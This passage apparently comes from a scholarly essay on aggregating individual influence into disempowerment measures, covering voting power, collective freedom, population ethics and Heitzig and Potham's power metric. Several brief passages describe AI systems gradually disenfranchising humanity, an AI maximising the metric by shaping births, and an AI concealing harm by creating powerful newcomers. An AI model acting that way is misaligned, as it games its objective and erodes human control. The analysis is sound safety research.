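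Measurement errors can also change the classification of someone near a cutoff. The original WEAI classifies a person's workload as excessive if she worked more than 10.5 hours in the previous 24. The pilot surveys kept interviews about a holiday or other non-working day, because dropping them would have cut the sample by about a quarter. Alkire and colleagues acknowledge that almost all time-use studies treat such data as accurate for groups, whereas the WEAI needs them to be accurate for individuals. Random errors partly cancel out in an average workload, but one unusual day can change whether a woman counts as empowered.

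Measures of depth give no credit for gains above the line. With a line at 10, four people with 10 each score the same as four people with 1,000 each. One remedy is to bring everyone up to the minimum first and then maximise the total. But Schmidt objects that this would rank a society where all four people have 10 above one where three have 100,000 and the fourth has 9. It is hard to believe that one person's last unit matters more than all those gains. The objection is weaker if the line marks the difference between having a choice and having none, though even then a benefit too small to notice could move someone across it.

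Schmidt prefers a smooth rule that gives gradually less weight to gains as people get freer. This avoids both the jump at the minimum level and the indifference to gains above it. Many people seem to like minimums, however. In an experiment published in 1987, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey asked groups of American students to agree on a principle for distributing income. The groups favoured maximising the average with a guaranteed floor, and fewer than 5 per cent of participants preferred to maximise the lowest income. Because the experiment was about income, it is only weak evidence about influence.

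Where the line is set may matter more than its shape. The table shows how many people in each society of five fall below each of three possible minimums. The percentages are average shortfalls as a share of the minimum, counting people on or above the line as zero.

| Minimum | Equal | Concentrated | One Left Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 0 people, 0% | 0 people, 0% | 1 person, 10% |
| 3 options | 0 people, 0% | 4 people, 27% | 1 person, 13% |
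| 5 options | 5 people, 20% | 4 people, 48% | 1 person, 16% |

By headcount, One Left Behind is the worst society when the minimum is two options and the best when it is five, while Equal drops from joint first to last. Accounting for depth puts Equal ahead of Concentrated when the minimum is five, but One Left Behind still comes first. Someone who could set the minimum after seeing the scores could often determine which society ranks first.

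Rawls made a similar complaint about guaranteed minimum incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that people would keep arguing over the right level and that richer people would keep trying to lower it. He considered a proposal to set the minimum at a third of the median income, which would at least give a definite figure. But a minimum level of influence tied to the median could hide the change that a measure of disempowerment should detect. The median in Concentrated is two options, so the minimum would be less than one option, and nobody falls below that. If most people lost their influence together, the median would fall, and the minimum would fall with it.

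## Influence that people have only as a group

All these rules start from a list of individual scores, so they give the same value to any two societies with the same list. That is a problem if people can do things together that none of them can do alone. Voting is a good test because the group's decision is clear and there is an established way to score each voter's part in it.

### The chance of casting a decisive vote

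The number of votes a person holds is a poor measure of their power. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Any two members make a majority and none can win alone, so the third has as much power as the first, despite holding less than a third as many votes.

Lionel Penrose proposed a better score in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. A voter's Banzhaf power is the chance that their vote decides the result when everyone else independently votes yes or no with equal probability. In the council, the other two members disagree half the time, so each member has a power of 0.5.

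Under a dictatorship, the dictator's power is 1 and everyone else's is 0, so the total is 1 however many people there are. Under majority rule with 101 voters, a vote is decisive when the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8 per cent of the time, so each voter's power is about 0.08 and the total is about 8. With a million voters, each has a power of about 0.0008 and the total is about 800. A voter's power falls with the square root of the number of voters, so an electorate four times as large halves each person's power and doubles the total.

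No voting rule gives a higher total voting power than simple majority. Napel explains that a voter's chance of getting the result they voted for is one-half plus half their power. Adding this up across all voters shows that total power equals the average number of people on the winning side minus the average number on the losing side. For any pattern of votes, that difference is largest when the bigger side wins, and majority rule guarantees that it does. With 101 voters, about 54.5 people on average get the result they voted for, compared with 51 under a dictatorship.

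Total individual power is higher under majority rule than under dictatorship, and so is the average when the population is the same. But the average is too low to reflect what voters can do as a group. A million voters together decide everything, yet each has a power of only 0.0008, which is very close to the zero that a dictator's subjects have and keeps falling as the electorate grows.

Heitzig and Potham's individual score has the same problem. They calculate whether a person could attain a goal by averaging over all the goals that other people might have. In a yes-or-no vote, this means assuming that everyone else votes at random. Suppose the only goals are that a motion passes and that it fails, with ζ set to 2. A dictator has two options, and each subject has half an option, because each result has an even chance whatever the subject does. In a democracy of a million people, each voter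 has about 0.5008 options. P at ξ = 1 is about −20.93 in both societies, with the democracy only 0.002 bits higher. The gap grows with the number of independent decisions, reaching about 2.3 bits for a thousand of them. The measure is still missing something, because it barely distinguishes democracy from dictatorship on any single question.

These numbers also depend heavily on the assumption that people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. If each of the million voters instead has a 51 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance that a given voter is decisive falls from 0.0008 to about 10⁻⁹⁰. Napel uses the assumption to compare institutions in general, not to predict particular votes.

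The main alternative to Banzhaf power is the Shapley–Shubik index. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) contrasts the two. Banzhaf power depends on how many "swings" a voter has, meaning cases where their vote changes the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik index considers every order in which voters could come to support a motion. A voter's score is the share of these orders in which they turn a losing group into a winning one. Exactly one voter does this in each order, so the scores always add up to 1, and their total can't distinguish a democracy from a dictatorship.

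### A group's power to act

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed a score for the group itself, the power of a collectivity to act, which is the share of all possible voting patterns that pass a motion. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, the score is one-half, because reversing every vote in a pattern that passes a motion gives a pattern that defeats it. The score is also one-half under a dictatorship. If a motion needs unanimous support, only one pattern passes it, so the score is about 3 per cent for five voters and less than one in 10³⁰ for 101.

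Coleman also scored each voter's power to prevent action, which is the chance that the voter could have defeated a passed motion by voting the other way. The table compares four rules for a group of five.

| Votes needed | Banzhaf power of each voter | Total Banzhaf power | Each voter's power to prevent action | Group's power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator's | 1 for one, 0 for four | 1 | 1 for one, 0 for four | 50% |
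| Any three | 0.375 | 1.875 | 0.375 | 50% |
| Any four | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 19% |
| All five | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 1 | 3% |

Adding up people's power to prevent action ranks unanimity first because everybody has a veto, but unanimity also leaves the group almost unable to do anything. The power to act, however, gives majority rule and dictatorship the same score. Total Banzhaf power ranks majority rule first, but it ranks dictatorship above unanimity, even though unanimity is the only one of the four rules under which nobody can have a decision forced on them.

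The United Nations Security Council is a real institution with a very low power to act. A resolution needs nine of the 15 members' votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If we ignore abstentions, as Napel does in describing the rule, only 848 of the 32,768 possible voting patterns pass a resolution, or about 2.6 per cent. This figure measures how much agreement the rules require. The Council passes a far larger share of what comes to a vote, because its members bargain beforehand instead of voting at random. A permanent member's Banzhaf power is about 0.05, roughly ten times that of an elected member.

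The importance of a group's low power to act depends on what happens when the group does nothing. If any resident of a valley can veto a proposal, blocking a new tax at worst leaves taxes as they are, but blocking a flood defence may let the valley flood.

### The locked room

Individual scores can also make a group look more powerful than it is, as in an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to leave, but the door will shut for good after one person gets out. As long as nobody goes, each of the ten is free to leave, so if we add up their individual freedom, the lock seems to make almost no difference.

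Cohen argued that workers under capitalism are unfree as a group even if each of them can rise out of the working class, because they can't all do it. He was responding to the claim that workers are free because any one of them can rise.

Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares Cohen's room with one that everybody can leave in turn. Suppose each person can only stay or leave. Each of the ten people then has two options in either room, for a total of 20 options or 10 bits. As a group, however, they can bring about any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of people inside and outside the second room, but only 11 in Cohen's room, where either nobody leaves or one of the ten does. The group therefore has 10 bits in the second room and about 3.5 bits in Cohen's.

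Heitzig and Potham's score avoids the overcount in Cohen's room because it averages over what others might want. If each of the others is as likely to want to leave as to stay, and everyone who wants to leave has the same chance of reaching the key first, then a person who wants to leave succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. With ζ = 2, each person has about 1.04 options, and the total is 10.4 instead of 20. In bits, though, the total is about 0.6, well below the group's 3.5. The ten people could talk and agree on who should leave instead of racing for the key. The averaging leaves out this ability to coordinate, so it also causes the undercount in voting.

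Philosophers have tried other corrections to the individual scores. A simple one counts a freedom only if everyone could use it at once. John Gray objected that telephone subscribers would then be unfree, since they can't all call at the same time. Matthew Kramer says that Cohen's prisoners lack something valuable, the freedom to leave without trapping anyone else. Schmidt replies with a variation in which you are innocent, the other nine are justly convicted criminals, and you have to wait two hours before you may use the door. Trapping the others would not be wrong, but for those two hours your freedom depends entirely on whether one of them leaves first.

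Schmidt's own solution draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are less free when somebody else has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Any of Cohen's prisoners can take away most of the others' freedom by walking out. The others can't reverse this or punish it afterwards, and they can prevent it only by leaving first, which would take away the same freedom from everyone still in the room. No telephone subscriber has that power, because blocking one person's call would take a great many subscribers acting together. On this view, each prisoner has less freedom in Cohen's room than in the room that everyone can leave, so the sum of their individual freedom is also lower, and the group doesn't need a separate score.

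That seems right about the locked room, but it doesn't solve much of the problem with voting. Accounting for domination would lower the scores of a dictator's subjects, and so widen the gap between dictatorship and democracy, but it wouldn't raise the scores of a million voters to reflect what they can do together.

### Scoring groups as well as individuals

The alternative, which Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote, is to score every group as well as every individual. A group's score would depend on how well its members could achieve collective goals. A million voters would then have two options as a group on each motion, as a dictator does.

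The first difficulty is the number of groups. A society of n people contains 2ⁿ − 1 groups, counting each person as a group of one. Five people form 31 groups, ten form 1,023, and 300 form more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Somebody would therefore have to choose which groups to score. Schmidt calls this the Selection Problem and considers it a good reason to score only individuals. One person may belong to a social class, a religious community, a community of hip-hop fans and the set of people who share her surname, and it is hard to see what principle would pick out the groups that count. Schmidt would include a collective freedom only where it is also a freedom for individuals. For example, a person's freedom to skate in a formation depends on other skaters joining in, but it is still part of her own freedom.

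Frank Hindriks, whom Schmidt cites, would restrict collective freedom to groups that can make decisions as a body. This would leave far fewer groups to count. Parliaments, companies and electorates would still qualify, but Cohen's ten prisoners wouldn't unless they organised themselves. The restriction would therefore exclude unorganised groups, whose members are often the people with the least influence.

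Sometimes an institution has already chosen the groups. When constituencies each send a delegate to an assembly, a voter's power over the final decision depends on the voter's chance of being decisive within the constituency and on the delegate's power in the assembly. Suppose one constituency has 10,000 voters and another has a million. The larger one has a hundred times as many voters, but each is about a tenth as likely to be decisive locally, so giving everyone equal influence requires its delegate to have ten times as much power. Napel calls this Penrose's square root rule, and notes that the case for it depends on how far one accepts the assumption that people vote independently and at random. The rule uses scores for groups only to work out scores for individuals.

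A second problem with counting powerful groups is that some of their members may have no influence. If five people decide by majority, any group of three or more can settle the result, which makes 16 of the 31 possible groups. If one of the five is a dictator, any group that includes him can settle it, which also makes 16. The count is therefore the same for both societies, although 15 of the dictator's 16 groups include people who contribute nothing.

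A partial remedy is to count only groups that would lose if any member left. Majority rule has ten of these, and each person belongs to six. The dictatorship has one, which contains only the dictator. RAND's measure, which is based on how many people belong to deciding coalitions, could use the same restriction so that it doesn't credit the dictator's subjects with power. But belonging to a deciding group doesn't show how much influence a person has. Everyone in an electorate of a million belongs to a vast number of such groups, but getting 500,000 other people to vote the same way is very hard.

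Group scores can also exaggerate what people could do together. A dictator's subjects might be able to overthrow him if they all rose up on the same day, but each has good reason to wait for the others. A score that assumed perfect coordination would credit them with the power to change their government, which they may not have in practice. A better score would allow for the chance that people fail to coordinate, much as Heitzig and Potham's individual score allows for human error. Estimating that chance would require knowing who trusts whom, who can communicate, and what happens to people who act first.

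### Control at the scale of humanity

Another way to avoid the Selection Problem is to score only one group, all of humanity. Chin and colleagues treat humanity as able to have or lose control, although it has no central authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and countless institutions. They argue that control at this scale is "humanity's collective capacity to set and reset goals" that determine its future.

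Their clearest example is the ozone layer. People found that certain chemicals were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, and the bans allowed the layer to begin recovering. Humanity as a whole evidently had a lot of influence over this result, but hardly anyone had a noticeable effect alone, so a list of individual scores would record very little of that influence.

On this account, control can also disappear without anybody taking it. Chin and colleagues describe how decisions to delegate gradually build up, many of them reasonable for the people making them. They also worry about dependence on a few similar AI systems, and report an estimate that by late 2025 three companies held 88 per cent of the market for supplying businesses with large language models. People who decide separately tend to make different mistakes, but those who rely on the same few models may all make the same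 one. For example, if a million voters each followed the advice of one of three equally popular assistants, they would vote as three blocs, and the formal rule of one person, one vote would no longer describe who decided the result.

This approach is vague because, if humanity's goals merely emerge from what everyone does, it is hard to tell a goal that humanity has set from something that has just happened to it. Chin and colleagues count going to war as a counterproductive decision by humanity, but someone could equally call a war a failure to make any collective decision. A collective can also set and achieve goals while many of its members have no say. Chin and colleagues suggest that the United Nations acted on behalf of humanity when it set its development goals, but most people had no direct part in choosing them.

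Bales avoids some of this difficulty by separating humanity's disenfranchisement from what happens to individuals. He relates disenfranchisement to losing "power-with", the ability to act with others for shared ends. Individuals can be incapacitated, and they can also be dominated, which means being under somebody's illegitimate power. Power over others can be legitimate. A basketball coach can decide how a team trains without disempowering the players, if they consent and the coach uses the power to help them. The eight billion subjects of a single human dictator are probably dominated, even though humanity isn't disenfranchised. Whether they are also incapacitated depends on how the dictator treats them.

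The three kinds of disempowerment also differ in whether one party's gain must be another's loss. Domination always has a victim, but one person can become able to do more without making others less able. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while also making patients able to do more. Bales therefore rejects the argument that AI systems must disempower people simply by becoming more capable. Systems with narrow goals might have power over people and still leave them able to live well and to steer civilisation. Systems whose goals covered long periods and required vast resources would be more likely to take away both abilities. He adds that many systems with narrow goals could together disenfranchise humanity even if none of them aimed to, so the combined influence of AI systems may also be greater than their individual scores suggest.

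Under Bales's distinctions, dominated people still count as disempowered even when humanity as a whole is powerful, but the distinctions don't include a way to weigh one kind of disempowerment against another. For a small voting body, Coleman's measure of the group's power to act and each member's Banzhaf power would cover much of the problem. Together they distinguish all four rules in the table. For humanity as a whole, nobody has a list of the possible decisions or a rule that turns people's choices into outcomes, so neither measure can be calculated without a model that supplies the list and the rule.

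## Changing populations, time and uncertainty

Equal, Concentrated and One Left Behind are easy to compare partly because each has five members. Real populations grow and shrink, and the rules differ on how a newcomer affects a society's value, even when nobody else's influence changes. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga define a critical level in *The structure of critical sets* as a level of wellbeing at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. The table applies the same idea to influence.

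| Rule | A newcomer leaves the value unchanged if they have | A newcomer raises the value if they have |
|---|---|---|
| Total in options | no options | any options |
| Total in bits | exactly one option | more than one option |
| Average | exactly the average score | more than the average score |
| Maximin | at least the lowest existing score | (never) |
| Number of people below a minimum | at least the minimum | (never) |
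| P | (never) | (never) |

### When people join or die

Eight billion people with a million options each have 8 × 10¹⁵ options in total. Someone with no choice still has one option, so slightly more than 8 × 10¹⁵ people with no choice about anything would have a higher total. Counting in bits rules out that case, because a person with no choice adds zero bits. But it still allows a case nearly as bad, in which about 1.2 trillion people with 1.1 options each have more bits in total than eight billion people with a million each.

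Parfit called the equivalent result for wellbeing the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that adding up wellbeing implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Someone could accept the counterpart for influence as a harmless fact about quantity, since a poor country can have a larger national income than a small rich one, but few people would call a society empowered because it had a vast number of members who could hardly decide anything.

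Giving priority to the weak can make this worse. If a rule adds up the square roots of people's scores in bits, one person with 16 bits contributes 4, while five people with one bit each contribute 5, even though they have only 5 bits in total. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* discusses this kind of result for wellbeing. It argues that the priority view doesn't directly imply that spreading less wellbeing among more people can be better, but that prioritarians are implicitly committed to principles that do imply it.

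One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from each score before adding. With a deduction of three bits, the 1.2 trillion people would greatly reduce their society's total. But adding four people with two bits each would then lower the total by 4, while adding one person with no choice would lower it by only 3, so the rule would rank the second addition as better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critical-level rules for wellbeing have a similar defect, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. These rules can imply that adding people whose lives are bad is better than adding people whose lives are worth living.

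The average rule avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it can count the arrival of a very powerful person as a loss. Someone with half a million options lowers the average in a society that averages a million. The rule also ranks a world of one person with slightly more than a million options above a world of eight billion people with a million each. This may be acceptable in a measure of typical influence, but the rule's treatment of death is harder to accept. If Person E in One Left Behind died, the average would rise from 6.6 options to 8, the lowest score would rise from 1 to 8, and nobody would be below a minimum of two options. The total in bits would stay the same, because E has zero bits. Of these measures, only the total in options would fall, from 33 to 32.

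Adding a person can never raise a maximin score, and maximin can prefer tiny populations. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, points out that one existing version ranks a single person above any population whose worst-off member has a lower score. One person with three options would therefore rank above eight billion people of whom one had two options and the rest had a million each. Another version, which adds a critical level to leximin, has the opposite fault, because it prefers a population with one more person even if everyone in it is barely above that level.

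Zuber's solution is to multiply the lowest score, if it is positive, by a factor that grows with the population. The factor would need a ceiling, or a large enough population with almost no influence would again outrank a smaller, powerful one. The factor would also do little for a measure of influence in bits, because the lowest score in any large society is about zero and would stay there after being multiplied.

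When a population changes, the result of a threshold rule depends on whether it uses the number or the share of people below the minimum. If ten of a hundred people fall below the minimum and a hundred powerful people move in, the number below stays at ten but the share falls to 5 per cent. The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index uses a share, so its value can improve without any change in existing members' lives.

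### Why P falls whenever someone joins

Suppose N people each have I bits. Each contributes a deficit of 2^(−ξI), so Heitzig and Potham's measure becomes:

P = −log₂ (N × 2^(−ξI)) = ξI − log₂ N

Doubling the population therefore lowers P by one bit. At ξ = 1, every person would need twice as many options to offset this. Eight billion people with 20 bits each score 20 − 32.9, or about −12.9. One person with no choice scores 0, so P ranks that person's world higher.

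Under the disempowerment focus axiom, adding anyone with finite influence lowers P, whatever its exact formula. Only an infinitely powerful newcomer would leave P unchanged. Adding a sixth person with four options to Equal, for example, lowers P from −0.32 to −0.58, the same score as One Left Behind.

In *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) studied a related problem about welfare measures that don't depend on prices. They found that such a measure must either count every addition as bad or count some additions of people whose lives aren't worth living as good. P does the former. If P applied to populations of any size, the best possible world would be empty, because the sum of deficits would be zero and P would be infinite. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) observe that additive theories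 of value usually give great weight to population size and so tend to favour humanity's long-term survival. P also ranks worlds by a sum, but every term is a deficit, so population size counts against a world.

Heitzig and Potham don't intend any of this, and they expect population size to cause problems. Their model has a fixed set of humans, which prevents the worst results. Someone who died would presumably stay in the set with a score near zero bits, so the death would lower P.

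Births are harder to handle. If people join the list when they are born, every birth lowers P, and an AI system that maximised P would have a reason to discourage births. If the list includes possible future people from the start, with no influence until they are born, each birth raises P, and the system would have a reason to encourage births. Both incentives are unrelated to how much influence existing people have.

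The mean version of P gives eight billion people with 20 bits each a score of 20. This fixes the comparison with the single powerless person, but newcomers and deaths again affect the score as they do under the average rule. At ξ = 1, Person E's death would raise the score of One Left Behind from 1.74 to 3 bits.

Using the mean also gives up a protection that disempowerment focus provides. Suppose Person A in Equal loses every choice, and four newcomers arrive with a million options each. The average deficit falls from 0.25 to about 0.22, and the mean version rises from 2 to 2.17 bits. Under P, no number of newcomers could offset A's loss. Designers have good reason to want that protection if they worry that an AI system might conceal harm to existing people by creating powerful new ones.

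### Combining different periods

Future people make population size important, and they also raise the question of how much later influence should count. Heitzig and Potham calculate P for each period and then combine the results into a long-term measure, L:

L = −log₂ (expected value of S^ρ)

S = sum over all periods of γᵏ × 2^(−ηP)

Here k is the number of periods from now. The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, η (eta) controls aversion to swings between periods, and ρ (rho) controls aversion to uncertainty.

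In the simulation for their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham set γ at 0.99. A deficit 100 steps in the future therefore counts for about 37 per cent as much as a present one, and a deficit 1,000 steps in the future counts for about one part in 23,000. At η = 1, moving a period 100 steps into the future changes its contribution as much as raising its P by only 1.45 bits.

Discounting is hard to reconcile with anonymity, the principle that it doesn't matter who has which score. If a period is a year, a person who lives a century from now counts for less only because they live later. Heitzig and Potham rule out equal weights by assuming "impatience", the condition that moving power to an earlier period always improves the score. A designer who cared equally about all generations could drop this assumption, because their model has a finite number of periods and the sum would stay finite without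 discounting.

Disempowerment focus also applies to time, so adding a period in which everybody is all-powerful changes nothing, and adding any other period lowers the score. With γ at 0.99, L is about −6.64 if P stays at 0 forever, but 0 if the world ends after a single period with P at 0. An early end to the world therefore looks like an improvement unless the model includes the periods afterwards and counts everyone as having no influence in them. L is safe for comparing futures of equal length, but not for deciding how long the future should be.

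The parameter η affects how the measure treats fluctuations in power. In an example from the 2025 version, one person has one bit of power and another has two, and then they swap. In the alternative, both have one bit and then both have two. Heitzig and Potham want the measure to prefer the swap, because the population's overall power stays steadier. At ξ = 1, the deficits in the two periods add up to 0.75 and 0.75 with the swap, and to 1 and 0.5 without it. If γ is 1, the two histories tie at η = 1, because the deficits total 1.5 in both. The measure ranks the swap higher when η is above 1, including at the 1.1 they used in the simulation, and lower when η is below 1. The 2025 version required η to be above 1, but the 2026 axioms allow any positive value, so they no longer guarantee that the measure prefers the swap.

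### People first or lifetimes first

L combines everyone's scores within each period before combining periods. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe doing the reverse, calculating a long-term score for each person and then combining those scores with the same aversion to inequality. The weights on a person's future power could reflect their life expectancy.

The table shows three histories of two people over two periods. The numbers under each person show how many options that person has. The last two columns are in bits, calculated with ξ = η = 2 and no discounting or uncertainty.

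| History | Person A | Person B | People first | Lifetimes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranks | 8, then 8 | 1, then 1 | −1.04 | −2.00 |
| Taking turns | 8, then 1 | 1, then 8 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Falling together | 8, then 1 | 8, then 1 | −2.00 | −1.04 |

Combining people first assigns the same value to fixed ranks and taking turns, because in every period one person has eight options and the other has one. Combining lifetimes first assigns the same value to taking turns and falling together, because both people have the same lifetime in each history. At ξ = η = 1, the order makes no difference and all three histories score −1.17, because all the deficits are added into one sum.

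Philosophers have debated the same choice for wellbeing. Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, discusses the view that people's lives as a whole should be equally good, and the objection that this allows great inequality at every moment. In an example from Larry Temkin, one man has health, wealth and a loving family for forty years, while another is a sick and lonely beggar. They then swap places for the rest of their lives, so their lives are equally good overall, but many people still see something wrong. Kappel argues that the objection, if it succeeds, supports the priority view rather than a revised ideal of equality, because people may be troubled by how badly off the beggar is and not by the gap between the two men.

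The standard form of the priority view doesn't settle the order either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it for lifetime wellbeing, whereas Kappel distinguishes several versions. For influence, each order has advantages. Nearly everyone has very little influence in childhood, and lifetimes first treats that as a stage of life instead of a permanent underclass. Unlike people first, it also distinguishes a ruling family from politicians who take turns in office. But two people who expect to take turns may never do so, because whoever has more power now can use it to stay in power. A good model would include that risk in the weaker person's lifetime score, but the risk would be hard to estimate.

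Heitzig and Potham chose to aggregate across people before aggregating over time, mainly for practical reasons. This order gives a value for the present, which is useful for discussing the balance of power between generations or between humans and AI systems, and which can serve as a reward in machine learning. It would also allow a constraint that forbids an AI system from reducing human power in the long run while it helps a particular user. They add that this order seems more common in applied long-term economics, while welfare philosophers tend to prefer aggregating over each person's lifetime first.

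### A lottery for influence

Uncertainty raises a similar question about order. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond criticised Harsanyi's utilitarianism with an example about a prize that only one of two people can have. In Fleurbaey's (2009) numerical version, from *Assessing risky social situations*, either Ann gets the prize, leaving her with 4 and Bob with 0, or a coin toss decides who gets it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. But one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0 either way, so a rule based only on outcomes ranks the two options equally.

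In the ex ante approach, economists judge people's prospects before the result is known, and in the ex post approach, they judge the possible outcomes. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a society can respect unanimous preferences in both senses under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where they aren't. Fleurbaey adds that even under risk, someone who also cares about inequality has to compromise.

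Suppose a fair lottery among five people decides who gets 64 options, and the other four get 2 each. Whoever wins, the outcome is a version of Concentrated. People first therefore gives the lottery the same value as Concentrated itself. The reverse order first works out each person's expected deficit:

1/5 × 1/64 + 4/5 × 1/2 ≈ 0.403

At ξ = η = ρ = 1, the five expected deficits add up to about 2.02, so both orders give −1.01 bits. At ξ = 2, with η and ρ still at 1, the people-first order gives 0.00 bits. The reverse order squares each expected deficit before adding, so the sum is about 0.81 and the score is 0.30 bits. Concentrated without a lottery would score 0.00 under the reverse order, so the extra 0.30 bits come from spreading the chances equally. Equal scores 1.68 bits under both orders, so a fair lottery is not a good substitute for sharing under either.

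Influence may not deserve such a reward. A ticket holder can't affect the draw, and a loser has no more power than if there had been no lottery. Heitzig and Potham's individual score still rewards the chance of winning, because it counts goals that a person might be able to reach later. Suppose there are 64 goals, two of which everyone can reach, and ignore any discount for delay. Before the draw, each person is certain of reaching those two and has a one-in-five chance of reaching each of the other 62. With ζ = 2, that is 2 + 62/25, or 4.48 options, which is more than anyone has in Equal. After the draw, four of the five people have only 2. A measure taken just before the draw would therefore look much healthier than one taken just after it.

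Judging prospects can also encourage endless redraws, because if a fresh lottery is always worth 0.30 bits more than a known winner, there is a reason to cancel each result and draw again. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, developed a variation on Harsanyi's theorem that allows for fair chances. Fleurbaey reports that they answer the objection about redraws by letting decisions depend on the past, so one fair draw is enough.

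Fleurbaey's more serious objection is that judging prospects can approve a change that is certain to end in disaster. In his example, climate change will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of wellbeing will be much worse, but everyone's expected wellbeing is unchanged, so an ex ante rule counts the change as harmless. The lottery for influence has the same problem. At ξ = 2, lifetimes first gives 0.08 bits to a society where all five people are certain to have 2.3 options. It gives the lottery 0.30 bits, even though it would give every possible result of the lottery 0.00.

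Uncertainty raises a separate problem when everyone shares the same fate. Suppose one coin toss decides whether all five people have eight options each or one each. Each person's expected deficit is 0.56 with the toss and 0.67 with 1.5 options for certain, so each should prefer the toss. People first at ξ = 2 and η = ρ = 1 ranks the certain 1.5 options higher. Its inequality aversion overrides a unanimous preference, even though everyone has the same number of options in every outcome.

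Some people would defend extra caution about shared risks, because bad luck for everybody at once is a catastrophe. Fleurbaey replies that this intuition probably comes from fear for later generations, whose interests a complete measure already includes. His reply is right about a complete measure, but a model of influence could easily omit an important effect of shared losses, that they may leave nobody with enough power to reverse them.

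Fleurbaey proposes finding the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome and then averaging those equivalents. When everyone shares the same fate, this method follows their expected interests, and when the final distribution is known in advance, it evaluates that distribution. For a single period, the people-first rule takes this form if η × ρ = 1/ξ, so at ξ = 2 the product must be 1/2. The rule then ranks the coin toss above a guaranteed 1.5 options, and a guaranteed 2.3 options above the lottery.

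Fleurbaey's proposal violates separability, so the right choice between two risky policies can depend on people whom neither policy affects, including the dead. People first avoids that dependence in a single period when η × ρ = 1, a condition compatible with his proposal only at ξ = 1. A designer who wants to protect the least powerful more than ξ = 1 does must accept either that dependence or sometimes overruling everyone's expected interests.

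## When the rules agree, and the case against a single number

Any rule for combining scores has some result that a reasonable person could reject, so it is useful to know when the choice of rule makes no difference. Economists test for this by lining up the people in each society from least to most influence and adding up their scores in that order. If one society's running sum is never lower than the other's, and is higher at some point, it has generalised Lorenz dominance over the other. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, credit the test to Anthony Shorrocks, who described it in 1983. An older version compares shares of the total instead of the scores themselves.

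Shorrocks's theorem is that if one society's running sums are never lower than another's, it ranks at least as high under every rule that favours more influence, doesn't favour inequality, and ignores who has which score. These rules include the total, the average, prioritarian rules, maximin and leximin. The theorem holds because you can always turn the lower-ranked society into the higher-ranked one by moving influence from people with more to people with less and then, if necessary, giving some people extra at nobody's expense. None of these rules counts either step as a loss. If the running sums cross, some of the rules will rank the societies one way and some the other.

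| Society | Running sums in options | Running sums in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Concentrated | 2, 4, 6, 8, 72 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 |
| One Left Behind | 1, 9, 17, 25, 33 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 |

Measured in options, every pair crosses. Equal is ahead of Concentrated for the first four people but far behind at the fifth, and it falls behind One Left Behind as soon as the second person is added to the sum. Measured in bits, Equal is never below Concentrated. Person A in Concentrated has six bits and could give one to each of the other four, which would leave everybody with two. One Left Behind still crosses both of the others.

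Headcounts are an exception to the theorem. They sometimes favour inequality, because helping a weak person can push a stronger one below the minimum. With a minimum of five options, for example, a headcount ranks Concentrated above Equal.

### Values and scale

The comparison between Equal and Concentrated depends entirely on the scale. Anyone who measures influence in bits and doesn't favour inequality in bits must rank Equal at least as high as Concentrated, however much or little they care about the weak. To put Concentrated first, they would have to reject bits. In the comparison between Equal and One Left Behind, the running sums cross on both scales, so people who agree to use bits can still disagree about whether doubling four people's options makes up for Person E losing all choice. That disagreement is about values.

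Chakravarty, Mitra and Mutuswami, in *Social Aggregations and Distributional Ethics*, explain which comparisons still hold when the scale changes. Any increasing transformation, including a logarithm, preserves who has more than whom. Only stretching or shifting the scale, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, also preserves comparisons between the sizes of gains. Maximin uses only the order of the scores, but running sums depend on the sizes of the gaps, so taking logarithms can change their result.

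The test is stricter in options than in bits, though. A society that passes in options always passes in bits, because any rule that doesn't favour inequality in bits doesn't favour it in options either. If Person A in Concentrated had 12 options or fewer, Equal would pass on both scales. From 13 to 64 it passes only in bits, and at 65 it fails on both.

Those limits are much looser in a large population. In the earlier example, where some of eight billion people rise from four options to a million and everyone else drops to one, the original society passes as long as fewer than about 24,000 people rise, counting options, or about 800 million, counting bits. Those are the break-even points for the totals, and below them all the rules that give more weight to the weak agree with the totals. So if a very small group gains and everyone else loses, people who disagree deeply about inequality may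 still agree that the society has lost influence. This depends on the cap of a million options, because without a cap one person's gain could outweigh any number of other people's losses when options are added up.

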